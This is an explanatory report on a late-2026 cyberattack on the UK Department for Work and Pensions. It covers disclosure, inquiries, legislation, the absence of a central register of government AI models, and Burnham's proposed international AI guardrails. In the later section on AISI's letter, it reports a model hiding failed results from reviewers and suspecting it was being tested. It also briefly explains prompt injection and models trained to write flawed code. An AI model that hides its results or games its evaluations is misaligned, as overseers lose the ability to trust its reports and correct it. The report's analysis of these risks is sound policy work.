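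### What secrecy would protect

"Origin" could mean who launched the attack or how they got in. Secrecy about how they got in is easy to defend until the DWP and anyone else with the same weakness have fixed it.

A precise list of affected systems could show other attackers how the department's systems connect, but a more general statement of the attack's scope, such as whether the attackers reached pension records, would reveal very little.

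Publishing the number of people affected would not help anyone break in. Attackers who copied data already know roughly how much they have. A large published figure might give a ransomware gang more leverage, but government departments are not supposed to pay ransoms.

Knowing the cost would not help an attacker much either, and the DWP had no estimate to withhold on 3 December, according to Greenwood's answer, published by UK Parliament. If the cost turns out to be large, the department will probably have to explain it in its annual accounts, which the National Audit Office checks.

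In a 7 December answer about self-employed claimants, also published by UK Parliament, Greenwood did not say how many had to report their earnings in person or by phone, or whether any were paid late. Those details seem unlikely to help an attacker, and the department may not have collected them yet.

The law also limits what McFadden can keep secret. If investigators find that the attackers got hold of personal data, the DWP must normally tell the data protection regulator within 72 hours of finding out. If the breach is likely to put people at high risk, the DWP must usually tell those people too.

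### The case for openness

The government also limited what it disclosed after an attack on the Legal Aid Agency, which pays for lawyers for people who cannot afford them. The agency noticed the attack on 23 April 2025. On 19 May the courts minister, Sarah Sackman, told the Commons that there were limits to what she could share during an investigation, but that the government wished to be "as transparent as possible with Parliament", according to Parallel Parliament's *Legal Aid Agency* (2025). Her reason would no longer apply once the investigation ended, whereas McFadden's, that detail could help future attackers, might still apply. But he went to the Commons sooner, four days after detection compared with 26.

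Sackman's later updates gave MPs most of the kinds of information that McFadden would not promise. In *Legal Aid Agency Cyber-Security Incident*, Sackman (2026) told Parliament on 14 October that criminals had exploited vulnerabilities in the agency's IT systems and copied personal data. She said what kinds of data they took and which years it came from, but she did not identify the vulnerabilities, so her statement was of little use to a hacker.

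Her statement also shows why people need these updates. The government had said the stolen data went back to 2007. Nearly 18 months after the agency noticed the attack, Sackman said a small proportion of the records were older, the earliest from 1978. Until then, someone who had applied for legal aid in 1995 had good reason to think their data had not been stolen. The DWP's first assurances about data could need correcting in the same way.

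The British Library disclosed more than the Legal Aid Agency. In March 2024, about five months after criminals attacked it, the library published its own review, reporting that they had probably got in through a remote-access server that did not require a second proof of identity at login. Other organisations could then check whether they had made the same mistake. The NCSC can pass on such lessons privately, but they may not reach a small council or a software supplier.

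McFadden's position also creates a conflict of interest. Whether neglect or a new kind of threat better explains the attack depends largely on how the attackers got in, and the ministers who might be embarrassed by that information will decide whether to publish it. They could reduce this problem without making everything public by letting Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see secret material, read the full findings and say whether the published version was fair.

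### Three inquiries, described twice

Burnham and McFadden each listed three inquiries on 30 November. Their lists cover roughly the same subjects in the same order, so they almost certainly describe the same inquiries, but the details differ. The table draws on the transcript of Burnham's hearing (Liaison Committee, *Evidence from the Prime Minister*, 2026), that day's Downing Street press release (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026), and KBY Technologies' summary of McFadden's statement.

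| Inquiry | Who runs it | Subject, according to Burnham and Downing Street | Subject, according to McFadden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent investigation | The government's chief information security officer (named only by McFadden) | The cause of the incident | The attack and how the DWP handled it |
| Expert-led review | The DWP, with experts not yet named | Lessons for the rest of government | The resilience of the DWP's digital infrastructure |
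| Cross-government review | Whoever the Cabinet Secretary commissions | All departments' cyber defences | How to speed up cyber defence across Whitehall |

The largest difference is in the first row. An investigation into the cause could stop once it had established how the attackers got in. One that also covers the DWP's handling should ask whether staff missed earlier signs and whether the department needed to shut down so many services. The chief information security officer works outside the DWP, which helps the investigation's independence, but is responsible for security across government. The investigation could therefore end up judging the rules and support that the officer's own office provides.

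The two accounts of the expert-led review are easier to reconcile. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that the review would also make the DWP's own services more resilient, which the press release did not mention. The review's independence will depend on who the experts are, because the DWP is commissioning a review of itself. An earlier outside review was due to report in December 2025, and the experts could check whether the department followed its recommendations.

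Burnham and McFadden described different tasks for the third inquiry. One is to find out which departments are weak, and the other is to make all of them improve faster. A short review could do the second reasonably well but would struggle with the first. GovAssure's independent reviewers assessed only 58 systems in its first year. A "rapid" review of every department will have to rely on those results, ask departments to assess themselves again, or ask only a few simple questions, such as how quickly each one installs security fixes. Constantin wrote that the Cabinet Secretary, the most senior civil servant, would review the defences, but Burnham had asked for the review to be commissioned, so somebody else may do the work.

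Ministers did not say whether they would publish any of the findings. The first report is the least likely to appear in full, because it will contain the details that McFadden wants to protect. The third could show which departments are easiest to attack. The expert-led review should be the easiest to publish, at least in part, since its lessons are meant for other organisations. Burnham also announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, but did not say whether it would receive the reports.

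### Is the urgent investigation new?

After the hearing, Martin wrote that it was unclear how the investigation Burnham had ordered differed from the normal response to an attack on a government system. This is a fair question, because the Department for Work and Pensions was already investigating with the NCSC and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre when it first disclosed the incident on the morning of 27 November.

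Departments also have standing instructions for such incidents, including a requirement to have plans for notifying the relevant bodies. In December 2025 Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, told an MP that these instructions were in the Government Cyber Security Policy Handbook, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2025).

If McFadden's description is right, the new investigation adds a senior official from outside the department and a review of the DWP's conduct. The technical work of reading logs and tracing the intruders is probably unchanged, and the NCSC's staff are still the obvious people to do it. Burnham's order may also have given the work higher priority, but ministers mentioned no extra staff or powers.

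### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Ministers also pointed to the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, which Parliament had still not passed when the DWP was attacked in November 2026. The government had introduced it in November 2025, as the minister Dan Jarvis reminded MPs the following March, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber-security* (2026).

The Bill updates 2018 regulations that cover organisations running essential services, such as health, energy and water. It adds data centres and managed IT providers, which run other organisations' computer systems. One break-in at such a provider can affect all of its customers.

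During a Commons debate on the Bill, an MP described the June 2024 attack on Synnovis, a supplier that runs blood tests for London hospitals. The attack delayed 1,100 cancer treatments, postponed more than 1,000 operations and led to a patient's death, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*. The MP also mentioned attacks on the British Library and the Electoral Commission, which are public bodies that do not provide the kind of essential service the Bill regulates.

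Organisations covered by the Bill would have to report a serious attack within 24 hours, instead of the 72 allowed by the 2018 regulations. They would report to their regulator and the NCSC, so this duty would not settle the argument about what to tell the public.

Downing Street promised "tougher fines for those who cut corners" but gave no amounts. As introduced, the Bill set a maximum of £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious failures. The current maximum is £17 million, so it rises only for organisations with a turnover above £425 million. One with a turnover of £2 billion could be fined up to £80 million.

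### An amendment that promises a review

The Bill does not cover the DWP. Downing Street said the government would table an amendment that "will commit to a review of whether government services should be covered". Even if Parliament passes it, the amendment will not give departments any new duties. The review would first have to recommend covering them. Ministers would then have to agree and either change the law again or use any powers the Bill gives them to extend it.

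Some coverage skipped these steps. KBY Technologies correctly described the amendment as being about whether government services should fall under the Bill, but then wrote that if it passed, departments could face the same reporting duties as the companies already covered. That could happen eventually, but passing the amendment would not be enough to impose those duties.

The amendment is also more cautious than it may seem, because the UK government had already said in January that it would be held to "equivalent cyber security requirements" to those in the Bill. The review will therefore be more about whether the law should enforce standards than about which standards departments should meet. Under the January promise, a department that falls short answers to other parts of government, whereas under the Bill it would answer to a regulator with legal powers.

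Fines would be the least useful of those powers. A department has no turnover, and a fine would only move public money between government accounts. The maximum fine of £17 million would be about 0.2% of the £8.7 billion the DWP spent in 2025-26 on things other than benefits and pensions. A regulator's power to inspect a department and order it to fix a problem would probably matter more.

The 24-hour rule would have made little difference in November, because the DWP detected the attack late on Thursday and was working with the NCSC by 08:11 the next morning. The Bill might have helped more if it had already applied to the DWP for several years, because the department would have had to repair weak systems sooner. Whether that would have stopped this attack depends on how the attackers got in.

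### The £500 million

Downing Street also said in its press release that the Budget had provided "another £500 million" for testing advanced AI models, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This came on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years.

The funding was not a response to the attack, because the Treasury takes months to prepare a Budget and ministers must have settled the figure before the DWP noticed anything wrong. The press release did not specify how they would divide the money or over how many years they would spend it.

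£500 million is not much for so many purposes. Split among the UK's roughly 32,000 schools alone, it would come to about £16,000 each, with nothing left for hospitals, councils or AI testing. It is also unclear whether the DWP will get any of it. The department could perhaps use some of the AI-powered defences, but the press release did not mention replacing old systems in central government, which is one of its most expensive problems.

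### The National Cyber Action Plan

The National Cyber Action Plan is separate from the Government Cyber Action Plan of January 2026. The January plan covers the public sector's own systems, while the national one is mainly about defending the wider economy against criminals and hostile states. Downing Street called the national plan a "generational upgrade" and said the government would publish it on 9 December. It had not appeared by 7 December.

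The National Cyber Action Plan was already about a year late. The government first meant to publish it as a national cyber strategy by the end of 2025. It then renamed the document and was close to launching it in July 2026, but postponed when Keir Starmer resigned. Officials next aimed for mid-November and missed that date too, Martin (2026) reported in *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* on 26 November, hours before the DWP detected the attack. A government spokesperson would not discuss the timing. Officials were already working towards 9 December, so when Burnham announced the date four days later, he was not reacting quickly to events.

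The delays had attracted criticism. In mid-November a House of Lords committee on national resilience said the government "appears complacent" about potentially catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks by Russia, China and Iran. The committee was particularly worried about crises that spread from one part of the economy to another.

On 3 December the Cabinet Office announced one part of the plan early, a ban on schools, councils and hospitals paying ransoms to hackers (*Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, 2026). The press release said Jarvis would unveil the ban in the plan "later this month", a vaguer date than the one Downing Street had given three days earlier.

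The ban is meant to make these organisations less attractive targets, because a gang that knows a hospital cannot pay has less reason to attack it. But some gangs may attack anyway, perhaps to sell the data, and a hospital without good backups would then have lost its quickest way to recover its records. The ban would also do little to deter a state that wants information or disruption. It would not have changed the DWP's position, because central government departments were already barred from paying.

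## Why is there no central record of the AI models government uses, and does that bear on the attack?

UK departments choose their own AI tools and are not required to report every model to the centre of government. The main compulsory scheme, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), covers only tools that affect the public fairly directly. The lack of a central record probably had little to do with the attack on the DWP. Burnham's claim was about AI that the attackers used, and no published evidence connects it with the AI that departments use.

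### Spencer's questions

In autumn 2026, Ben Spencer, the Conservative shadow minister for AI, sent departments a series of written questions about their AI. The broadest, number 44419, was about the models in use across government. The minister Stephanie Peacock replied that there was "no central tracking" of them.

Spencer was almost certainly not reacting to the attack. He tabled question 44448 on 18 November, eight days before the DWP detected anything. Parliament numbers written questions roughly in the order it receives them, so he had probably tabled 44419 by then too. Peacock's reply probably came within days of the attack, which made it easy to connect the two.

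Lilian Greenwood said in answer to Question 44448 that the DWP did not use any open-weight model published by a developer based in China, according to UK Parliament. She answered on 26 November, the day the department detected the attack. So the DWP apparently knows enough about its own models to rule out a category of them. "No central tracking" means that nobody has compiled what the departments know, which is less alarming than if the departments did not know.

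Some politicians worry about Chinese open-weight models even though a department can run one on its own computers without sending data to China. They are partly concerned about how the models behave, since a developer could, for instance, train a model to write insecure code in certain circumstances, and a department might not notice for years. In a joint report dated 20 November, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that the security of Chinese models can differ from that of others in ways that ordinary tests may miss.

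Greenwood's answer has limits. A British or American company can adapt a Chinese model and publish the result under its own name, and the DWP could then truthfully say that the developer was not based in China. Greenwood also did not mention suppliers, whose software the department might use without knowing which model runs inside it.

The Foreign Office gave a narrower answer to the same question on 2 December. UK Parliament's *China* (2026) records Uma Kumaran's reply that the department does not make Chinese open-weight generative models "available to staff on our cloud platforms". Spencer had asked whether the department used any such model. Kumaran's reply does not cover models on other equipment, or AI that sorts or predicts things instead of generating text or images, though the department may use neither.

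Because there was no central record, Spencer had to ask departments separately, and each chose its own wording. A central record would have let one official answer for all of them in the same terms.

In October he had also asked the DWP what discussions about buying AI it had held with the NCSC, the Government Cyber Unit and the Government Digital Service, which runs shared digital services. Greenwood replied on 2 November that suppliers had to provide evidence about their AI and its security, and that the department's checks continued throughout a contract, according to UK Parliament. She did not say whether any discussions had taken place.

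### How the ATRS works

The ATRS is a standard form on which public bodies describe an algorithmic tool, meaning software that uses rules or a trained model to produce a result, so it covers some tools that don't use AI. The Data in Government blog post *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) calls it one of the world's first measures of its kind.

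A team that wants to use a new tool goes through roughly these steps:

1. The team checks whether its organisation has to file. All government departments do. So do arm's-length bodies, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day, if they provide public services or deal directly with the public, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025).
2. It checks whether the tool is in scope. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the main test, which is whether the tool has "a significant influence" on a decision-making process that affects the public. A tool that interacts with the public directly is also in scope.
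3. It checks the exemptions. These broadly follow freedom of information law, so a department can withhold details for national security, or because fraudsters could use them to avoid detection.
4. It fills in the form. The first part is a short summary for the general public. The second is more technical and covers who is responsible for the tool, how staff use its results, which models and data it relies on, and what could go wrong.
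5. It publishes the record on GOV.UK and should update it when the tool changes.

One of the DWP's records describes Online Medical Matching, a tool for Employment and Support Allowance claims. It compares what an applicant has typed about their health with a standard list of conditions, which saves staff from looking up each one. The ATRS suits this kind of tool well, because an applicant might want to know that software had interpreted their words and can find this out from the record.

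The ATRS is government policy, not law. Ian Murray explained in February 2026 that the government enforces it through spending controls. Before a team receives money for an in-scope tool, it must commit to publishing a record, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026).

The commitment to publish has not yet produced a record, though, and the spending check applies only when somebody asks for money. A supplier may add an AI feature to software that a department already pays for. Anyone can download an open-weight model for free, although running a large one takes expensive hardware. Spending controls are therefore quite likely to miss the kind of model Spencer was asking about.

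### Why 157 records are not a list of models

The GOV.UK repository held 157 records on 23 November 2026. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* gives an earlier, undated count of 136 records from 73 public bodies, fewer than two each on average. The DWP, the department under attack, was one of the two departments that had published the most records.

Nobody outside government can say what share of its AI the 157 records cover. Murray said in February that departments were using a growing number of AI tools, but that no "single mandated reporting mechanism" counted them all.

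The share is probably small, mainly because of what the ATRS is for. It helps people find out how software affects decisions about them. A security team is more interested in what a tool can reach and how much harm it could do, and these invented examples show how far apart the two concerns can be:

| Tool | In scope of the ATRS? | Harm if the model proved unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that gives jobcentre opening hours | Yes | Low: some people turn up at the wrong time |
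| Model that ranks benefit claims for fraud checks | Yes, but the department may withhold details | High: it could delay payments or expose claimants' data |
| Assistant that helps programmers write code for benefit systems | Probably not | High: flawed code could reach many services |
| Tool that summarises internal meetings | Probably not | Moderate: its notes may contain confidential plans |

The coding assistant is the most important omission. It can usually read much of a department's code and, with enough permissions, run commands. But because it does not deal with the public or decide claims, a team could leave it out of the ATRS without breaking any rule.

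The records are also organised by tool, though one tool may use several models and dozens of tools may use the same one. An official could still read all 157 records and list the models in them, which became easier after the government updated the form in March 2024. According to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2024), the update was meant to separate information about models more clearly from information about datasets. Tesseract Academy has since combined the records into one collection because it found that publishing them one at a time hid the overall pattern.

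Even a complete set of public records would be an awkward basis for a security inventory. If researchers found a way to make a particular model leak data, a page naming every department that used it would help attackers choose their targets. *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an article on the OECD's AI website, describes the standard as a balance between maximum transparency and keeping digital services secure. That is reasonable for a public register, but a team responding to an emergency needs the details it leaves out, so at least part of a full inventory would have to stay private.

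### Why nobody has made a full list

Ministers from both main parties have given similar answers for years. In June 2023 Alex Burghart, then a Conservative minister at the Cabinet Office, said information on departments' use of AI to make automated decisions was "not centrally held", according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2023).

In April 2025 an MP asked the Labour government which generative AI and language models the public sector was using. Feryal Clark replied that there were "a number" of them, some commercial and some built in-house, and that the ATRS had the details (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2025). In February 2026 Murray also pointed to the ATRS when asked whether the government kept or planned a register of AI systems (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). Peacock's answer was franker than either, because she did not present the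 ATRS as the record the questioner wanted.

One reason for the gap is that each department is responsible for the AI it adopts, as Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2025) reports Clark saying in another answer. This makes sense for choosing tools, since the DWP understands benefit claims much better than the Cabinet Office does. But it gives departments little reason to keep the centre informed, because they would have to fill in a government-wide list that mostly benefits whoever coordinates a response.

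Responsibility for AI within central government has also kept changing. The government disbanded the group that oversaw delivery of its AI strategy in March 2022 and did not set up a new board until October 2023, according to the National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024). Even then, the draft strategy for AI in the public sector did not settle whether the Cabinet Office or the science department, DSIT, was in overall charge.

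DSIT later took the lead, but Burnham's government moved to disband it within days of taking office in July 2026. Saran (2026) reports in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* that peers used an urgent question to press ministers on what would happen to AI funding and strategy. According to Public Sector Executive, one of the main jobs of the new AI Taskforce, on which Narayan works with Lord Vallance, is to help public services use AI. If ministers judge the taskforce by how much AI departments adopt, it may not prioritise keeping a register, which has to be maintained for years to be useful.

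The ATRS has spread slowly. It became compulsory in February 2024, but the first phase covered only the 16 largest ministerial departments and the tax authority, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Two years later Murray was still describing a "phased mandatory rollout". A list of every model would probably take longer than the ATRS, which covers only a limited set of tools, unless it required much less information about each one.

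The Cabinet Office now plans to build a central view of AI use across government. How much this helps with security will depend on what it records. An entry such as "the DWP uses AI to sort letters" would help a minister decide where AI saves money, but it wouldn't help someone find every copy of a faulty model. Each entry would also need to list at least the model, its version, its supplier, the systems the model can reach and a person to call.

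The government says it manages the risks in other ways. Sarah Jones told Parliament in June that departments give their staff AI tools that have passed security checks (Parallel Parliament, *Home Office*, 2026). The UK also helped to write an international standard, EN 304 223, which sets basic security requirements for organisations that develop or use AI (UK Parliament, 2026). These measures are sensible and make it less likely that a department will pick an unsafe model. But if a model passes the checks and turns out to be unsafe a year later, they would not help anyone find where it is being used.

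### Would a record have helped the DWP?

Spencer has criticised the lack of tracking, and the campaign group The Citizens argues that it weakens the government's preparation for attacks. Nothing in Peacock's answer or in ministers' statements about the DWP shows that the lack of tracking weakened the response to this attack.

A central record would list the AI that government uses, so it would not include the attackers' tools. If the attackers had, for example, used Artex, the free hacking software that the NCSC named in November, with an open-weight model on their own machines, even a complete record would not have helped the DWP foresee the attack or identify which weakness they would try.

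A central record would matter more if the attackers had got in through one of the DWP's own AI tools. They might, for example, have uploaded a document containing hidden instructions that a model then followed, a method called prompt injection. No official has suggested this happened. If it did, the DWP's own knowledge of its tools would have been more useful than a central list, except for warning other departments that used the same tool.

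Such a record could also have helped a little in ruling out a false alarm. A department's own AI agents can produce the kind of rapid, unusual activity that Burnham took as a sign of AI, so investigators would want to check that it didn't come from an authorised agent or a contractor testing the department's defences. A good list of the agents allowed on the network would make that quicker. But the DWP could do this with its own records, and officials had presumably ruled out a false alarm before McFadden called the attack deliberate and malicious.

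The Citizens' argument is more persuasive as a criticism of the government's record-keeping in general. Auditors had already found that departments kept poor track of their machines and software, and the missing record of AI models may be part of the same problem. Even then, the list of machines and software should come first, because the attacks the NCSC had seen relied on known weaknesses.

A central record could also help the government prepare for a different kind of attack, one aimed at the AI that departments use. Such attacks will probably become more common as departments give AI agents more access. So The Citizens may be right about preparation in general, even if the lack of a record made no difference in November.

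### What a record would be good for

Suppose researchers discover that a popular model has been adding a hidden flaw to the code it writes. With a good central record, officials could look up the model, find that, say, 14 tools in nine departments use it, and phone the named contact for each tool that same morning.

Without a central record, they would have to write to every department and public body, which would then have to ask their own teams and suppliers. Something similar happened in December 2021, when researchers found a serious flaw in Log4j, free software that programs use to keep logs. Many organisations took weeks to find every copy because it was hidden inside products they had bought.

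The DWP and the Foreign Office each took eight days to answer Spencer's question about Chinese models. They would surely move faster in an emergency, but perhaps not within the few hours that the NCSC now recommends for urgent fixes.

The House Homeland Security Committee's report compares Chinese AI models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Removing embedded equipment takes years and costs billions of dollars, according to the report. A model should be easier to replace than a phone mast, since it is only a file or an online service, but it may be harder to find because it isn't visible.

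The best argument for keeping a central record, as well as one in each department, is that it can reveal a risk no department could see by itself. If ten departments each relied on the same company's model for a fairly important service, each might reasonably decide that it could cope without the model for a day. But if the company were hacked, or withdrew the model, all ten services would fail together, and the departments would compete for the same specialists to repair them.

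A central record would also help establish who is responsible. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told MPs on 12 October that the government would set up a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. When an agent misbehaves, that team will want to know whose it is and who can switch it off. If the agent belongs to a department, the team could find both answers in the record within minutes. If it belongs to a criminal or an AI company, the record would only help rule out the departments.

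Any inventory would still be incomplete, because it would miss the unapproved chatbots that officials use and probably many models inside suppliers' products. It would also go out of date quickly. If government used 500 models and replaced each twice a year, someone would have to record 1,000 changes a year, or about four every working day. An out-of-date record could do harm, because a department missing from the list might assume it was safe.

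A central record of AI models would help only if someone acted on it, so the Cabinet Office would need staff who could do that at short notice.

### Lists in other countries

The US has gone further than the UK. An executive order of December 2020 told federal agencies to list their uses of AI each year, and Congress later made this a legal requirement. The 2024 inventory listed more than 1,700 uses, over twice as many as the year before and about eleven times the number of ATRS records. The two are hard to compare because the US government is much larger and its inventory includes many internal uses that the ATRS leaves out, though it largely excludes defence and intelligence.

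The American inventory lists uses of AI, so as a security tool it has some of the same weaknesses. An agency can describe what its AI does without giving the model's exact version, and an annual list can be many months old when someone needs it. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Americans already use Chinese open-weight models widely but that much of this use is "hard to track", and it headed one group of recommendations "Know What Is Running". The finding covers the whole economy, most of which does not have to file anything, so it does not show that the federal inventory has failed.

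Australia requires less detail, but almost all of its agencies comply. Since February 2025, federal agencies have had to publish statements about how they use AI. Of the 126 agencies tracked by ANU Cybernetics' *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI*, 112 had published a statement, 11 were exempt and three had yet to comply. Some statements may not reveal much, since the tracker found no original wording in one department's.

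No one could have foreseen the Medicare breach from the statements, because they describe the AI that Australian agencies use, and the agent responsible belonged to OpenAI.

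## Does the attack support Burnham's case for international rules on AI?

If people used AI tools to attack a government department, that is a good reason to keep powerful models away from criminals and hostile states, as Burnham proposed on 30 November. But his main worry that day was that developers could lose control of their own AI, and the attack is weak evidence for that.

### What Burnham proposed

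Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He gave the House of Commons Liaison Committee four principles as a starting point, which Downing Street calls guardrails:

- Control: AI does what we want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Transparency: developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
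- Independent verification: outside experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
- AI for good: the public can trust that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and developers keep it out of the hands of "bad actors".

Burnham suggested to the committee that the independent experts might work inside the AI labs. The Prime Minister's Office did not include this idea in its press release.

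Burnham hopes to turn the principles into a "Manchester Compact" at the G20, a group of large economies that includes the US and China. The UK takes over the group's presidency at a meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, and he will host the leaders' summit in Manchester in November 2027. AISI was due to publish proposed international standards before the Miami meeting. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other governments.

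G20 agreements are political promises that no court enforces, so the compact would depend on each country passing its own rules. In the UK, Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered to have AISI evaluate their models, but Downing Street announced no law requiring them to cooperate.

The new AI Cabinet Committee, which Burnham will chair, is responsible for pursuing AI's opportunities while managing it safely. These aims will sometimes conflict, for example if safety tests delay a model that could shorten hospital waiting lists. A Prime Minister can settle these conflicts faster than two departments can, but he also has a strong interest in economic growth.

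### What AISI told him

Recursive self-improvement means AI developing more capable AI without human involvement. Each generation of models would build the next, so progress could speed up while people understood less of it.

A partial version of recursive self-improvement already exists. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on the day of the hearing, AI agents now write code, run experiments and sometimes test their own ideas, while people still set priorities and judge the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

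Burnham took his evidence from the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), dated 29 November. In it, AISI's directors told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was accelerating development. They also wrote that there were "no known methods" for making sure a model always acts as its developers intend, as Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*.

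The letter cites figures from two companies. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares. This measures how much OpenAI used the agents, which may not match how much they achieved. Leaving out shares also makes a big difference at an AI company. If a hypothetical researcher got $500,000 in salary and $1 million in shares, agents valued at twice the salary would be worth $1 million, less than the researcher's full pay of $1.5 million.

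More strikingly, Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, which means the share doubled at least every six weeks on average. Growth has to slow, because two more doublings would take the share past 100%, but even if it slows a lot, AI could soon lead most of the work. What the figure shows depends heavily on what Anthropic counts as leading.

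Faisal also describes AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The model hid failed results from reviewers, and in 85% of runs it suspected that it was being tested. When checking transcripts for known safety violations, it missed them in 19% of cases, and in 51% when it could also see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Perhaps the written reasoning made bad behaviour sound justified. The result matters because companies will probably rely on AI to check much of what thousands of agents do, since people cannot read it all.

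De Zoete and Burnikell called it "highly uncertain" how far AI would go in building AI, and used the same words about their main conclusion, that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The passages Burnham read out give no probability, so one listener might have imagined a 5% chance and another 50%. Either chance could justify precautions if the harm were great enough, but a 50% chance would probably justify different precautions from a 5% chance.

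The Reuters story in The Straits Times omits some of this caution. It attributes to AISI the statement that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", but according to the Liaison Committee's transcript, Burnham added that comment himself after he finished quoting the passage.

There is other evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Its estimates of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, so what used to be a year's progress would take Anthropic between about four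 and 11 months.

### Which guardrails would help against an attack like this one?

If McFadden was right that the attack was deliberate, people chose to misuse AI, whereas de Zoete and Burnikell were writing mostly about AI that might not do what its own developers want. The guardrails apply to these two problems quite differently:

| Guardrail | Attackers misusing AI | Developers losing control of AI |
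|---|---|---|
| Control | Little help: the AI may be doing exactly what the attackers want | Main purpose |
| Transparency | Some help: a company could report that a customer was using its model to hack | Strong help: outsiders would learn early when a model misbehaved |
| Independent verification | Some help: experts could test how easily hackers get around a model's safeguards | Strong help: experts could test whether a model deceives its developers |
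| AI for good | Main purpose of its clause on bad actors | Little help: a well-meaning developer can lose control too |

Control is Burnham's central principle, but it is the least relevant to the DWP attack, because an obedient model would also obey a hacker. Developers can train models to refuse to help with hacking, which is a kind of control, but this only works if attackers cannot remove the training.

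The Medicare breach in Australia would have been a better example for Burnham, since no outside attacker was directing OpenAI's agent. Better control of the agent might have prevented the breach, and the Australian government would have found out sooner if there had been a duty to report incidents quickly.

Transparency could have helped the DWP's investigators if the attackers used a commercial model, but not if they ran an open-weight one themselves.

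Burnham's fourth guardrail is the most relevant to the attack and probably the hardest to implement. He told the committee that developers should concentrate their models "in the hands of good actors". A company can control who uses a model on its own servers, but not who uses an open-weight one. The NCSC had found attackers using cheap open-weight models that autumn, so a rule that covered only commercial services would leave a large gap.

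To close the gap, governments would have to restrict which models developers may publish. Burnham did not ask for this when he set out the guardrail. Restrictions would harm defenders who use open-weight models, as well as universities, small companies and public bodies that use them to save money and keep their data private. They would also need China's agreement, since Chinese developers publish many of the most widely used open-weight models.

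The summit may also come too late for the current generation of models. AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag implies that they will match GPT-6.2 Astra by May 2027, six months before the leaders meet in Manchester, and no agreement could recall copies already downloaded. According to The Straits Times, Burnham accepted that the world could not wait for the summit. The standards due before the Miami meeting are therefore an early test of whether he has a plan for open-weight models.

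### How Burnham joined the two problems

Burnham's link between the attack and the letter was the rise in AI-assisted attacks during November, from which he concluded that "something is changing".

Something was probably changing, but the rise in attacks shows only that more attackers were using AI. If every AI company stopped developing new models tomorrow, the danger of recursive self-improvement would largely disappear, but criminals could still attack another department with the tools they already have. An attack like the one on the DWP is about as likely whether or not AI will ever build its own successors, so it is almost no evidence about whether AI will do so.

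The AI Security Institute's primer gives a better reason to connect them. If AI speeds up AI research, models could become much better at hacking before anyone has measured the danger or prepared defences. On this argument, even people who care only about cyberattacks should want to know how fast AI companies are automating their research. But this is a forecast about future attacks. The DWP's attackers may have used an ordinary model and an old flaw, which would not be a sign that AI research had sped up.

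In its press release, Downing Street cited the attack as a reason to keep people "safe at home" and then immediately discussed the reviews of government defences and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. This narrower argument is easier to defend than what Burnham told the committee, because better defences would help however AI develops.

Burnham promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, two months before the DWP noticed anything, so it would be unfair to say that he invented his plan to take advantage of the attack. He spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November, when the attack was already news, but the letter that followed was about a problem that AISI must have been studying for much longer. The attack did help him by giving a rather abstract warning a concrete example with a well-known victim.

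### Reactions

Byrne welcomed the principles as "really good to hear" and said they echoed a report on AI safety he and his colleagues had published two weeks earlier. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes his transcript of the exchange. Meg Hillier, the chair, called the principles "very clear", though she may have been moving on to the next subject rather than endorsing them.

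Byrne then asked whether the AI companies would go along with them. He pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company used AI "to keep AI safe". He almost certainly meant METR's report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), Anthropic removed the evidence METR considered most useful, on the grounds that it might help competitors.

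METR's study was close to the independent verification Burnham wants, since outside experts examined internal data and interviewed staff. But the company decided what the public could read, and the guardrails do not specify who should make that decision. A government could let AISI see the full evidence and publish only its conclusions, as an auditor does.

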